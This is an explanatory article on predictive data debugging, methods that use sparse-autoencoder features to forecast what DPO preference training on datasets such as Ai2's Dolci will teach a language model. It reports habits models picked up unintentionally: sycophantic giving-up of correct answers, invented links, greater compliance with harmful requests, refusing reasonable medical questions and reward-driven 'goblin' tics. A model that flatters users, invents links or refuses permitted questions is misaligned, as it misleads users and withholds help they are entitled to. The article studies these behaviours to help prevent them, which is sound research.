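# Predictive data debugging: estimating what a model will learn from preference data before training

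## What preference training is and how it teaches unintended lessons

Predictive data debugging is a family of methods for estimating which habits a language model will pick up from a preference dataset before training. A preference dataset is a list of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Developers use this data late in a model's development to make it more helpful, safer or easier to read, but the model often picks up other habits too, such as padding its answers, flattering the user or inventing links. The aim is to predict those habits from the data and find the examples that would cause them, then change the data or the training before the full run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, coined the name in June 2026 in *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post that accompanied a research paper.

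ChatGPT learned an unintended habit from a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at first, but it grew with GPT-5.4, and staff then connected it to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread beyond the personality, with mentions rising by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

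OpenAI withdrew the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to curb the model's mentions of goblins with a written instruction in Codex, its coding tool. A developer would have wanted to know beforehand that the reward favoured mentions of creatures and that the habit would spread to ordinary conversation. The habit came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a reward signal scores them, rather than from a fixed set of preference pairs. But OpenAI notes that such a tic can spread further when developers reuse the model's outputs as preference data.

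### Where preference pairs come from

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate example responses. Preference training starts from the model saved at the end of that stage, called the SFT checkpoint. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen (better) response and a rejected (worse) one. Comparisons are practical because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

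*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the SFT checkpoint writes both responses and human labellers pick the better one. In much open data, no human now makes this choice. One example is the data for Tulu 3, a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models in full. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers took responses to each prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The resulting mixture has 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

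Ai2's later dataset, Dolci, supplied the preference pairs for its Olmo 3 models and is the one most of this research has examined. Its preference portion contains 259,922 prompts, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, drew from real user chats, coding, mathematics, science and other sources; about a tenth are safety prompts. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give the breakdown:

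- 125,000 "delta learning" pairs, which have no judge at all. A large model, Qwen3 32B, writes every chosen response and a model about fifty times smaller, Qwen3 0.6B, writes every rejected one.
- 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models.
- 10,000 pairs built on conversations of several turns, where the two versions differ only in the last reply.

Ai2 deliberately made the chosen and rejected responses very different in quality. Its first set of judged pairs used only capable models and brought no improvement over its older data, probably because the chosen and rejected responses were too alike. The developers then always included responses from weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one.

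In nearly half of Dolci, any difference between Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, wanted or not, is also a difference between the chosen and rejected responses. One such difference is length, because larger models write more, and model judges also rate longer answers higher. Before filtering, a fifth of the delta-learning pairs had a chosen response at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Ettinger and colleagues found that models often learn a bias toward length along with the intended signal, so they capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn portions. They could do this because length is easy to count and they already suspected it was a problem. The cap would not have filtered out unrelated differences, such as chosen responses mentioning goblins more often.

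### What the training rewards

Ai2 trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly and needs no separate model to supply rewards. Rafailov and colleagues define its loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

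Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin $m$, which measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

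Take an invented pair. The prompt asks how long to boil an egg. The chosen response gives the right time under a bold heading, with a joke about a goblin guarding the pan, and the rejected response gives a wrong time in plain prose. Before the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0 and $m = 0$. The loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the update, is

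$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right]$$

Each training step moves against this gradient, making the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, which starts at 0.5. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 8 while that of the rejected one has fallen by 12. The margin is then $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ and the weight is 0.12. At a margin of 4, the weight is 0.02 and the pair has almost no further effect on training. If the model had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −2, the weight would be 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

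The formula doesn't record why the chosen response won. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same update that favours the right boiling time also favours the bold heading and the goblin. A single pair isn't enough to separate these properties. Across a whole dataset, a property that appears equally often on both sides tends to cancel out, while one that appears more often in chosen responses accumulates. Every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5, so it makes sense to look for these properties before training. Some can be addressed by changing the loss. *Tulu 3* used a variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of its response, which counters the pull towards long answers but not the pull towards the goblin.

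### Why a dataset can be read as a list of lessons

A more general result shows where all these updates lead. Preference training aims for a model $\pi$ with a high average reward $r(x,y)$ that stays close to the model it started from. In symbols, it maximizes the left-hand side below, where the second term is the penalty for drifting away (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by $\beta$):

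$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the same quantity with the reward moved inside the logarithm. Up to a constant, it measures how far $\pi$ lies from the distribution in the denominator, so it is largest when the two match:

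$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best possible model is therefore the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, a change called an exponential tilt. With $\beta = 0.1$, if two responses start out equally likely and one gets 0.2 more reward, it ends up $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so small accidental rewards can have large effects. But because a tilt only multiplies existing probabilities, preference training has great difficulty teaching something that the SFT checkpoint almost never does.

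DPO has the same optimum. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. For two responses to the same prompt, the $Z$ term cancels, and the difference in reward is exactly the margin from the DPO loss. A DPO-trained model therefore has an implicit reward, which has to be worked out from the preference pairs because nobody wrote it down.

The researchers at Goodfire went one step further. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat the reward as a bundle of judgements about separate concepts, a concept being a property of text that the model represents internally, such as refusal, bold formatting or flattery. If $c_i(x,y)$ scores how well a response expresses concept $i$, and the concepts are statistically independent, then

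$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. For the egg, the sum might have one term for correctness, one for bold headings and one for goblins, and the developer wanted only the first. On this view a preference dataset is a list of lessons, some of them accidental, and debugging it means finding the accidental ones and taking them out of the sum.

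The independence assumption is strong, because bold type, tables and emoji tend to appear together, and Bhalla and colleagues found that intervening on one usually changed the others. A lesson also need not be visible in any single pair. Blank and colleagues found that when a user pushed back on a correct answer, Olmo 3 7B gave it up 12% of the time at the SFT checkpoint and 32% of the time after DPO on Dolci. Yet when they searched the dataset, they found only 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and in none of them did the assistant give in to a false correction. The signal came from slight differences between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses, spread over the whole dataset, which a person reading one pair at a time would not have noticed.

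### How to measure a concept inside a model

To use the sum of concepts, a researcher needs a number for each concept in each response, and several of the methods take that number from the model's internal computation. When a model with 8 billion parameters reads the word "goblin", each of its layers turns the word into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many concepts correspond roughly to a direction. To find a direction for cheerfulness, a researcher collects cheerful and neutral answers to the same prompts, averages the activations of each group and subtracts the neutral average from the cheerful one. Adding that direction to the activations while the model writes should make its answers more cheerful.

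A probe uses a direction to measure responses. Given a few hundred refusals and as many ordinary answers, a researcher can find the direction that best separates their activations, then score any new response by how far its activations lie along it. Probes are quick and need little compute, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that they detect correlations rather than causal variables. For example, a probe meant to detect bold type may respond to any heavy formatting.

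A probe also needs someone to name the concept first, so it is little help in finding habits that no one expects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a short list of active features out of many thousands, and it learns those features without being told what they should be. One feature might be active on bold text in web pages and another on bold text in scientific manuscripts. Researchers work out the meanings after training, usually by having a language model describe passages on which the feature is active. The SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained had about 65,000 features, with roughly 128 active on any one token. On Dolci, which was not part of its training text, it accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations. The features do not capture the other 17%, and the descriptions are a model's guesses.

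Goodfire argues that using the model's activations is better than asking a language model to read the dataset and list its faults, because the language model would have to predict what a different model will learn. The activations come from the model that is about to be trained, but one still has to train it to test whether they indicate what it will learn.

### Why the research needed open models

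Most developers who release a model's weights release only the finished version. The methods here also require the individual preference pairs, which they score, and the SFT checkpoint, which is used to compute activations and to show how the model behaved before preference training. Ai2 publishes both for Olmo 3, together with its training recipes and OLMES, a suite of tests for general capability. Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire paper's main authors, told Ai2 (2026) that his team could change one component of the pipeline and measure the effect against the official Olmo checkpoints, without guessing which part was responsible. The open recipe also let the team repeat the training on Meta's Llama models to check whether the same data produced the same fault.

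Ai2 divides debugging into three questions: what changed, which training examples caused the change, and whether it can be corrected without losing improvements elsewhere. Goodfire answers the first question before training. It predicts the change using only the preference pairs and the SFT checkpoint, and reports an R² of 0.9 between its forecasts and how the trained model changed. Explanation starts from a behaviour already seen in a trained model and works back to the pairs responsible, as Goodfire did when it found that DPO on Dolci had made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Correction involves changing the data or the objective and training again. A method can do well at one of these tasks and poorly at another. For example, Goodfire located the pairs that teach a model to supply links, almost all of them invented, on sensitive topics, but its corrections only partly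 reduced this behaviour.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the results. It is building the techniques into Silico, its platform for firms that train or fine-tune models, which it describes in *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Other groups work on the same problem under other names.

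## Comparing chosen and rejected responses concept by concept

DPO adjusts a model according to the differences between the two responses in each pair, so Goodfire's forecast begins with a list of those differences. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the reason explicit with a simplified model, in which the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the feature values of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ for the weights. The margin in the DPO loss then becomes

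$$m = \beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^{\top}\left[\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\right]$$

Subtracting the rejected response's features from the chosen response's leaves only the features that differ. Because every pair counts equally at the start, the first update over the whole dataset changes each feature's weight in proportion to its average chosen-minus-rejected difference. Suppose goblins appeared in 6% of chosen responses and 2% of rejected ones. The average difference would be +0.04, so a developer could tell from the data alone that training would start by making goblins more likely.

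A real network has no fixed list of features, but much of its gradient cancels in a similar way. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined gradients from 1,000 preference pairs in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Under DPO, more than 90% of the gradient entries were near zero, compared with 4–20% under supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, this happens because the two responses share many tokens, especially near the beginning, and the contributions of those tokens cancel.

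The simplest comparison is to average each SAE feature over the chosen responses and subtract its average over the rejected ones. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) did this in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons released by Anthropic. As expected, features for crime and violence were stronger in the rejected responses, but so were features for formal language, quotations and transition words. When the researchers read the data, they found that raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and a useless one. The raters consistently picked the useless one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence, while the harmful answer was long and full of quotations. A more conventional SAE did worse, producing features such as "specific bicycle components" that had little to do with the data.

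A plain subtraction mixes specific lessons with general differences such as length, and single features can be too narrow or noisy to interpret. *Anatomy of Post-Training* therefore groups features into broader concepts and compares each part of the dataset with the rest. Bhalla and colleagues use two pipelines for this. The feature-conditioned pipeline starts from a concept in the responses and searches for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalize it. The prompt-conditioned pipeline starts from a kind of prompt and searches for what the chosen responses do differently there.

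### Grouping features into concepts

For the feature-conditioned pipeline, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example responses and trained an SAE on the activations of the resulting SFT checkpoint. The paper describes this SAE in two conflicting ways. In the main text, it reads layer 24 and was trained on a mixture of LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and FineWeb, a collection of web pages. In the appendix, it reads layer 20 and was trained on 750 million tokens from a 60/40 mixture of the Pile, a large open text collection, and LMSYS. The appendix is probably the better guide to the run behind the numbers below, because it gives the full training recipe and reports how much of the activation variance the SAE reconstructs on each dataset (84% on the Pile and 86% on LMSYS). The paper doesn't reconcile the two descriptions, so anyone repeating the work would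 have to choose the layer themselves, and the choice matters because different layers can represent different concepts.

A single SAE feature is often too narrow to be useful on its own, and a general preference for bold text, for example, may be split between several of them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features that tend to be active on the same texts. For each pair of features $g$ and $h$, they record whether each one fired (was active at all) on each sample of the SAE's training text and compute the mutual information,

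$$I_{gh}=\sum_{a=0}^{1}\sum_{b=0}^{1} q_{ab}\,\log\frac{q_{ab}}{q^{g}_{a}\,q^{h}_{b}}$$

where $a$ is 1 if feature $g$ fired and 0 if it did not, and $b$ is the same for $h$. The share of samples with a given combination is $q_{ab}$, while $q^{g}_{a}$ and $q^{h}_{b}$ are the shares for each feature on its own. Mutual information measures how much one feature's firing reveals about the other's. The researchers divide it by $\sqrt{H_g H_h}$, where $H$ is the entropy of a feature, a measure of how uncertain its firing is. Two features that each fire on 5% of samples then score 1 if it is always the same 5%, and 0 if they overlap only as often as chance would produce.

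The top 1% of feature pairs become links in a network. Leiden community detection then divides the network into groups with many strong links inside and few between them. The researchers discarded groups of fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters. The clusters come from general text, so Dolci's preference labels had no influence on them. The tests exclude features that ended up in no cluster, so the method will miss any concept that only those features capture.

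### Grouping pairs without looking at which response won

The next step is to divide the dataset into parts. Bhalla and colleagues ran the pairs through the SFT checkpoint and the SAE, and kept the 259,842 with text in both responses. For each response and each feature they recorded the firing frequency, which is the share of the response's tokens on which the feature is active. They then computed, for pair $i$ and feature cluster $R_m$,

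$$s_{i,m}=\sum_{g\in R_m}\left(c_{i,g}+r_{i,g}\right)$$

where $c_{i,g}$ is the frequency of feature $g$ in the chosen response and $r_{i,g}$ its frequency in the rejected one. This turns each pair into a list of 814 numbers, one per concept, that describes what the two responses contain without regard to which of them won. The sums are not divided by the size of the cluster, so clusters with many features, or very active ones, have the most influence on what happens next.

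Bhalla and colleagues rescale every list to the same length, so that only the proportions between concepts matter, and sort the pairs into 512 data clusters with spherical k-means. This algorithm assigns each pair to the centre whose direction is closest to its own, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Some pairs activate so few clustered features that their direction is unreliable, so they set aside the 5% with the least activity (12,993 pairs), which leaves 246,849. The data clusters contain between 28 and 2,025 pairs, with a median of 401.

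Grouping pairs by how their chosen and rejected responses differ would make the test circular, even though that difference is what the researchers want to know about. For example, two prompts might both ask for graphic violence. In one pair the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies, and in the other the reverse is true. Grouping by the difference would put these pairs in separate clusters. Because the clusters were made this way, the test would show that refusals are chosen in one and rejected in the other, even if someone had assigned the labels at random.

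The sum $s_{i,m}$ is nearly the same for both pairs, so they are likely to fall in the same data cluster. We can then measure which side the labels usually favour in that cluster. If the labels were random, the average preference would be about zero.

### Scoring which response expresses a concept

To measure which side expresses a concept, Bhalla and colleagues treat a feature as present in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens. With that threshold written as $\tau = 0.01$, the score for each feature is

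$$b_{i,g}=\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g}>\tau\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g}>\tau\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A feature therefore counts +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if it is present only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The score for the whole feature cluster is the average over its features:

$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m} b_{i,g}$$

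Suppose a feature cluster for refusal has 10 features. In one pair, 1 feature is present only in the chosen response, 7 only in the rejected response, and the other 2 in both or neither. The score is $(1-7)/10=-0.6$, which means the rejected response is much more of a refusal than the chosen one.

The researchers also compute a version that adds up the differences in frequency without a threshold. The interactive viewer uses it for looking at individual pairs, but they left it out of the tests because large clusters with very active features would dominate, and because a feature that fired on just one token of a long response would still count. However, the threshold makes the test better at detecting a habit that appears in only one response than a habit that appears in both but more often in one. For example, if a feature for bold text fires on 30% of the tokens in the chosen response and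 2% in the rejected one, it is present in both and contributes nothing to the score.

### Comparing each part of the dataset with the rest

For each data cluster $B_k$ and feature cluster $R_m$, the effect is the difference between two averages:

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\bar u^{\,\text{in}}_{k,m}-\bar u^{\,\text{out}}_{k,m}$$

The first is the mean score over the pairs in the data cluster, and the second is the mean over all the other pairs, leaving out the 5% with little activity. A positive effect means the chosen responses lean towards the concept more in this cluster than elsewhere.

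The researchers compare each data cluster with the rest of the data rather than with zero because many concepts lean slightly towards one side throughout the dataset. For example, they note that if chosen responses are generally longer, more features will cross the threshold on the chosen side. (Length can also have the opposite effect, since a single firing is enough in a response of 50 tokens but a response of 500 tokens needs six.) Suppose that features for detailed explanation have an average score of +0.1 in every part of the dataset. A test against zero would flag them in nearly all 512 clusters. Subtracting the mean outside the cluster gives an effect of about zero in each, so a cluster stands out only if its average differs from the rest.

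This subtraction also hides any difference between chosen and rejected responses that is uniform across the dataset. That could matter a lot for Dolci, where the same two models wrote nearly half of the pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared training on pairs from a single pair of models with training on pairs built using a larger pool of models and a judge, keeping the prompts and the difference in quality fixed. The training dynamics differed substantially, and the paper concludes that the single-pair data contains systematic signals beyond the intended preference. Such signals could raise the inside and outside means together and so disappear from the effect. The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to small differences across all of Dolci could be an example. Finding such signals requires looking at a concept's overall lean before any subtraction.

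Two further numbers help to judge an effect. Cohen's $d$ divides it by the pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of how much individual pairs vary:

$$d_{k,m}=\frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The Welch statistic $z$ divides it by the standard error, which measures how uncertain the difference between the two averages is:

$$z_{k,m}=\frac{\Delta_{k,m}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

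Here $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the standard deviations of the scores inside and outside the data cluster, and $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of pairs.

### A worked example

Suppose the refusal cluster has these scores in a data cluster of 400 pairs. The scores are invented, but the group sizes add up to the real total for Dolci.

| | Pairs | Mean score for refusal | Standard deviation |
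|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the data cluster | 400 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Rest of the data | 246,449 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

The effect is $-0.42-(-0.02)=-0.40$. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.20, close to the outside group's, because that group is so much larger. This gives $d\approx-2.0$. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.35^2/400+0.20^2/246{,}449}\approx0.0175$, so $z\approx-23$.

Refusals in this part of the dataset tend to be in the rejected response, while elsewhere they are spread almost evenly between the two sides. This suggests that DPO will make the model less likely to refuse similar requests. The effect of −0.40 is a difference in feature scores, not a predicted fall of 40 percentage points in the refusal rate. It also doesn't show whether the change is a fault, which depends on the prompts. The data is weakening a safeguard if they ask for help with building weapons, but correcting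 a model that refuses too readily if they ask how to kill a process on a computer.

A $d$ of 0.8 is already a large effect by the usual convention, which Goodfire repeats in its viewer. In this example, though, $d$ depends almost entirely on the variation outside the cluster. Dividing by the standard deviation inside the cluster, 0.35, would give about −1.1, which is still large but less extreme.

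The Welch statistic treats the pairs as independent, but many pairs in a dataset like this share a topic, a template or a source, so a $z$ of −23 is weaker evidence than it would normally be. Goodfire warns that the size of $z$ is inflated and recommends using it for ranking, without converting it into a probability. Ranking by $z$ can still place small effects too high, because the size of $z$ grows with the size of the data cluster. With a standard deviation of 0.20, an effect of only −0.02, which few developers would care about, would have a $z$ of about −4.5 in a cluster of 2,000 pairs.

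### Choosing which results to look at

The 512 data clusters and 814 feature clusters form 416,768 combinations, and some will look striking by chance. Bhalla and colleagues therefore keep a combination only if the feature cluster has at least 10 features, the data cluster has at least 25 pairs, and the effect has the same sign in the odd-numbered and even-numbered rows of the dataset.

They then rank the remaining combinations by the smaller of the effects in the two halves, ignoring the sign. If the refusal effect were −0.37 in one half and −0.43 in the other, its score would be 0.37. An effect of −0.05 in one half and −0.75 in the other would have the same average but score only 0.05, because it depends on an unusual group of examples in one half.

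The ranking filters out more false results than the sign check. If the labels carried no information, the two halves would still agree about half of the time, so the sign check alone would let through a very large number of false results. The halves are also not fully independent. If a dataset contains many near-copies of one prompt, some will probably fall in each half, and the effect will appear to replicate. The pipeline produces a list of candidates for a person to examine.

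### Starting from the prompt

The data clusters above come from the responses, which is a problem for concepts such as refusal. A sentence like "I can't help with that" looks much the same after a request for bomb-making instructions as after a harmless question about cold medicine. The other response in the pair may show what the request was about, but the method doesn't ensure that the two kinds of request end up in different clusters. The prompt-conditioned pipeline groups by the prompt instead.

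Bhalla and colleagues compute how often each feature fires and its maximum activation, separately for the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The maximum shows whether a feature appears strongly anywhere in the text, and the frequency shows how widespread it is. They put the prompt values in one table, $P$, and the chosen-minus-rejected differences in another, $D$. Both tables have a row for each pair and a column for each feature. The researchers drop features that appear in fewer than 200 pairs, and response features whose differences hardly vary from pair to pair.

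They then cluster the features separately in each table, using a sample of 30,000 pairs. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique for compressing tables, reduces each feature's column to 128 numbers, and k-means groups features with similar numbers. This puts together prompt features that tend to fire on the same prompts, and response features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together across pairs. For example, bold headings and bullet points might form one cluster if chosen responses tend to add both at once.

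These response clusters do depend on the preference labels, unlike the 814 clusters of the other pipeline. The test still isn't circular, because the researchers select pairs by their prompt, and the prompt is the same for both responses. For each prompt cluster they score every prompt, either by the share of the cluster's features that fire on it or by their average activation, and take the highest-scoring prompts up to a fixed maximum. For the responses, they first standardize each feature's difference:

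$$\tilde D_{i,g}=\frac{D_{i,g}-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $g$'s difference over the whole dataset, with a tiny minimum on $\sigma_g$ to avoid dividing by zero. The response score is the average of these values over the features in the response cluster. A score of +1 means that those features are, on average, one standard deviation further towards the chosen response than usual. There is no threshold, so this score registers an increase in bold text even when both responses contain some.

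The test then proceeds as before, subtracting the mean score of all the other pairs from the mean score of the selected pairs and computing $d$ and $z$. The paper does not specify the number of prompt clusters, the maximum number of prompts selected for each, or which of the alternative statistics it used, so anyone repeating the work would have to choose these.

In another invented case, refusal features are slightly more common in chosen responses across the whole dataset. The prompt-conditioned test gives an effect of +0.8 for prompts that ask for weapons and +0.6 for prompts that ask for everyday medical advice. The developer would want the model to refuse the weapons requests, but the medical examples will teach it to refuse reasonable questions. The overall average doesn't separate the two effects, so a developer who saw only that figure might think the safety data is working. An intervention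 against refusal in general would weaken both effects.

Because these results are more detailed, each depends on fewer examples. Prompt clusters often make up only about 0.1% of Dolci, or roughly 260 pairs, and a pattern that rare may not change the model noticeably. The predictions do match the trained model less closely than those of the feature-conditioned pipeline. Bhalla and colleagues suggest using each pipeline to check the other. For example, if refusals lose unusually often in one data cluster, a developer can look up which prompts are responsible. The developer can also check whether a response concept behind one prompt type's suspicious effect is winning elsewhere.

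### Why not cluster the text directly?

A more common way to explore a large dataset is to convert each text into an embedding and cluster the embeddings. An embedding is a single list of numbers from a model trained to place similar texts close together. Goodfire objects that this list combines every property of the text. In the earlier egg example, both responses are about boiling an egg, so their embeddings would probably be close together. Subtracting one embedding from the other would not show how much of the difference was the right boiling time and how much was bold type or goblins, because the individual numbers have no ready interpretation.

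With SAE features, each number in the difference has at least a candidate meaning. *Interpretability as a new paradigm for data science* compares features to tags on a text, which can be used to group texts by properties other than their subject. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) had already used SAE features to describe what human raters prefer. It trained its SAE on text embeddings, which suggests that embeddings and SAE features can be combined.

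*Anatomy of Post-Training* does not repeat its tests using embeddings or a language model that reads the data, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from using the model's own activations. Simply clustering prompts by embedding might find some of the same groups of examples, particularly where the subject matter is unusual.

### The viewer and its labels

Goodfire has published the results for Dolci as an interactive viewer. It shows two maps, one of the data and one of the feature clusters, in which nearby points have similar activity. Clicking a feature cluster shows its description, its features, and the data clusters where the concept leans most strongly towards the chosen or the rejected responses. In one of the paper's examples, a user selects a feature cluster about Jewish and Christian scripture, doctrine and worship, and sees where in Dolci such text is more common in the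 chosen responses than in the rejected ones. In another, the user starts from prompts requesting taboo or illicit fiction and sees which concepts are more or less common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

Each feature cluster also has a badge showing whether it is usually active in chosen responses, rejected ones, both or neither. Goodfire bases the badge on prompts where the cluster is strongly active and uses a 95% confidence interval to avoid drawing a confident conclusion from a handful of pairs. The badge shows a concept's overall lean toward chosen or rejected responses, which the comparison between inside and outside removes.

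The paper's appendix ranks combinations by the smaller half-effect, while the viewer's default ranking uses what Goodfire calls the interaction. This is the part of an effect that remains after subtracting the average for that data cluster across all concepts and the average for that concept across all data clusters. If the rejected responses in a cluster were nearly empty, almost every concept would lean towards the chosen side, and that cluster could fill the top of the list. The interaction ranking moves such results down and brings up concepts whose effects are unusual in one cluster. Users can also rank by the size of the raw effect, and they should probably try more than one ranking, because a broad problem and a narrow one can appear in very different positions.

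A language model writes a title, a description and keywords for each data cluster, based on 30 prompts from near the centre and 20 chosen at random. GPT-5 mini describes the individual features. The labels are not used in the clustering or the tests, so a wrong label cannot change an effect, but it can mislead a developer about what the effect means. If the cluster labelled "refusal" in the worked example actually responded to any polite apology, the data would be teaching the model to apologize less, which might not affect the model's safeguards.

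There are several ways for a label to go wrong:

- The labelling model reads prompts, although the data clusters come from the responses. A cluster held together by a style of answer could get a title about whatever subject its prompts happen to share.
- It reads only the last 600 characters of each prompt. A long jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) may set up its fictional world at the start, and the label could miss it.
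- Fifty prompts are an eighth of a typical data cluster and about 2.5% of the largest one, so a harmful minority can go unmentioned.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* gives some idea of how reliable such descriptions are. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B explain each feature and then use the explanation to decide which new passages would activate the feature. Average scores for different SAEs were between 0.81 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 between features, and the researchers describe both writing and scoring the explanations as very noisy. Those scores are for single features in other models, and a label for a whole cluster has to summarize much more varied material. Bhalla and colleagues browsed the examples by hand to check the behaviours they report. A developer who plans to delete or rewrite part of a dataset would need to do the same, reading the chosen and rejected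 responses as well as the prompts.

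## How closely the predictions match the trained model

The chosen-minus-rejected scores describe the preference data, so to test them as forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO for one epoch, using each preference pair once. Before and after DPO, they sampled rollouts (the model's own responses) on Dolci prompts and measured the SAE features in them. They then compared the observed change in each feature cluster with the change forecast from the preference pairs.

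The R² was 0.9 for the feature-conditioned pipeline and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned one, which correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76. Concepts more strongly associated with the chosen responses than with the rejected ones mostly became more common in the model's own writing. DPO's first update pushes in that direction, but the result wasn't guaranteed, because the weights of the pairs change during training and a model can learn to assign a higher probability to someone else's response without writing like it.

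Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the small size of many prompt clusters, often about 0.1% of the data. Sampling noise could also have contributed. A random sample of 10,000 prompts from Dolci would include about ten from a cluster of that size, and ten rollouts give a poor estimate of how often the model flatters the user. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts or rollouts, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from noise.

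### What an R² of 0.9 means

R² is the share of the variation in the observed changes that the forecast accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m (o_m-\hat o_m)^2}{\sum_m (o_m-\bar o)^2}$$

Here $o_m$ is the observed change in feature cluster $m$, $\bar o$ is the average change over all clusters, and $\hat o_m$ is the change expected from the forecast. Bhalla and colleagues describe the result as a correlation, so $\hat o_m$ presumably comes from a straight line fitted to the points. R² would then be the same even if every observed change were a tenth as large. A developer can fit the line only after training, so before training the forecast gives the direction and relative size of the changes but not their absolute size.

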